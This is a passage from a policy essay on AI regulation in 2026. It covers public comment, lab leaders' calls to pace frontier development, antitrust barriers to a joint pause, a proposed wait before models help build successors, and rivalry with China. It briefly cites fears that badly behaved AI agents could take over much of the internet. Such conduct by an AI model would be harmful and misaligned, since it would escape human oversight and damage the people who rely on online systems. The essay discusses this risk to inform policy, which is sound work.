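There is better evidence about public comment. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the replies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. These findings contrast with other researchers' earlier warnings that companies could use their technical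 knowledge to dominate the evidence that regulators see.

Public comment therefore gives officials evidence that companies do not supply, but officials may not act on it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In another study they cite, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they referred to comments.

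Limits on staff moving between government and industry would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious the problem was in the United States, though some expected it to grow once regulators had real power. But a strict ban would make it harder for the government to hire people who understand frontier models.

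Public funding would deal with that shortage more directly. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that officials depend less on companies' expertise, and finding independent funding for auditors and university research. The strongest evidence for this comes from aviation, where the FAA has relied on Boeing's engineers.

Outsiders also need to see proposals early. One of the experts thought the stage before a bill exists might matter most, because whoever writes the first draft decides much of what follows. Anthropic had shared its draft with only a few offices, and promised changes within two days of the draft becoming public. Congress could get the same scrutiny without a leak by requiring its members to publish any draft law that a company gives them.

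## Whether rival companies can slow down without the state

If AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, the public would have less need for a regulator that the companies might capture. In 2026 many of their leaders said they wanted to slow down, and events soon tested whether they could do it without the government.

### From the staff statement to Trump's refusal

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed its letter. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

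On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case the world needed them later, but did not ask any company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

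The signatories worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors and each generation may arrive faster than the last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

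Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it kept its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step on its own, and Amodei did so for Anthropic. He warned that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

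Altman and Musk backed him the same day, as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports, and Hassabis soon did too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own.

### What the companies did next

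Altman partly agreed with Johnson. On 14 September he wrote that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable.

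In September, OpenAI paused some of its training again, and it also dropped plans to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra after the new model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic brought in evaluators and later delayed training its next model. Companies can therefore slow down alone, at least for weeks at a time.

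The White House accord of 29 September sets no limit on how fast its signatories may develop AI. The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually. At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

By early November the Washington Post had found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Both companies had said that pacing did not mean stopping, so the releases did not break a promise. But neither had said what pace would be slow enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were keeping to such a pace.

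### Why each company wants proof

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. Suppose six companies agree to pause, and each thinks every other company is 90% likely to comply. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five rivals comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A pause can therefore look too risky even to a company that mostly trusts its competitors. If inspections raise the figure for each rival to 99%, the chance that all five comply rises to about 95%.

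Embedded evaluators are meant to verify from inside a company that a training run has really stopped, which rivals cannot learn from a press release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and awkward even for well-meaning ones. Without a law, a company could also send its evaluators away.

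The companies would also have to agree on what to check. In an essay published in June, Anthropic said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Such details would make a pause easier to trust, but would also make it look more like an illegal agreement.

### When a joint pause becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering the justification. An agreement to restrict output is a classic example, and companies that agree to stop developing and releasing products are, on the face of it, restricting output.

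Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

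| Arrangement | What each company promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | It contracts separately with an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a formal agreement |
| Formal agreement | It promises its rivals that it will pause under set conditions | Highest, because a court might condemn it outright |
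| Legal requirement | It obeys a statute that tells it when to stop | Largely gone |

The shared auditor does not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Felstead's most troubling point is that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating needed to make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Johnson was therefore right that companies may slow down by themselves, but rivals have the least reason to join the kind of slowdown that is legally safest.

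The companies' best defence would be that the pause protects the public. To use it, they would first have to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, and even then the defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results.

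Frontier AI may be different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. A pause triggered by a failed safety test is also easier to justify than a blanket ban on bidding. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic for these reasons. But antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if a pause cost customers $2 billion and the companies lost in court, they could owe $6 billion. The prospect of years of litigation might also deter companies from pausing, even if they would eventually win.

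The federal government could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidance that explains when it would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, though state attorneys general could still sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, were already reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors when Felstead wrote in June.

A statute would be a cleaner solution. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, those that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The White House accord gives no such protection because it creates no legal duty. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use one to cover ordinary collusion. Any permission would need to be narrow, and someone outside the companies would have to keep it narrow.

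### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published separate plans for controlling the pace of AI. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let public agencies or licensed private bodies block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

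Amodei's most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control.

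A made-up example shows why a fixed wait might work like that. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Five generations would take just under 12 months, and the last would take only about 11 days. A 60-day wait after each of the first four would add about eight months if all work stopped during each wait. The wait has little effect on the pace of development while a generation takes a year, but slows it greatly once a generation takes a few weeks.

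Researchers could keep working during the wait, however, by using the previous model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days in total. The wait would still give people time to study each model before it influenced the next. Like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, it would be hard to check without an inspector inside the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to develop shared standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman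 complain that they now make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If *L* is the model's average prediction error, known as cross-entropy loss and measured with natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. GPT-4's perplexity was therefore about 2.5, meaning its average uncertainty was like that of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they would be. He has not proposed that range as the limit.

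Perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as a computing threshold. Exame points out that laboratories test on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the figure measured after pretraining. Outsiders also cannot check a result based on OpenAI's private code. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. An independent tester could run each company's model on the same secret text, but would need access to every model.

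Amodei welcomed the measure, so the two plans could be compatible, though they differ mainly on who would be in charge. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's essay gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If companies settled those questions by contract, they would come close to the formal agreement that Felstead considers riskiest. OpenAI's plan may therefore need the state's permission more than the other plan does, even though it relies less on the state.

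Others think both plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Competition with China

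The same fear is the most common objection to any American slowdown. Supporters of safety rules reply that the rules cost too little to decide a race with China. This is convincing for testing and audits. Even if compliance cost a frontier developer $100 million a year, ten times the figure used earlier to compare large and small companies, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

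A compulsory wait delays companies as well as costing them money, and the reply is weaker on the delay. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock are right about the 126 days, and China kept to its present pace, a 60-day wait could use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei still thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He would also protect the lead by preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models, which companies can guard themselves, and by restricting sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, which only governments can impose.

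American developers are usually only a few months apart, so the rival most likely to overtake a cautious American company is another American company. Congress could bind both without China's agreement. This is a good argument for national rules even without an international deal, provided the rules delay American companies by much less than their lead over China.

A longer slowdown would need other countries to join. Koonin, the physicist who favours compulsory record-keeping, identifies verification, national self-interest and the technology's beneficial uses as constraints on slowing AI.

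Verifying a slowdown is harder between countries than between companies in one country. An American evaluator can work at OpenAI if OpenAI agrees, but neither American companies nor Congress can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent. Governments would have to negotiate that access, perhaps starting with the large stocks of chips that training requires. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to verify that the other had stopped a training run.

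National self-interest limits what a government will offer. Trump expects the winner of the AI race to take nearly everything, and a leader who believes that has little reason to slow down. China's government also has reasons to be suspicious. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for export controls makes that reading understandable. Industry leaders cannot promise restraint on behalf of either country, and a single government can promise it only for its own companies and may decide not to.

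A broad pause would delay beneficial uses as well as dangerous ones, because the same general-purpose model might help design both a medicine and a weapon. This is a reason to prefer narrower limits, such as a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor, during which doctors and biologists could still use it. Industry experts are well placed to say where such a limit would do the least damage to useful work. But they have no special right to decide how much of a national lead to give up for safety, and without a law they cannot make a rival company give up any of its lead.
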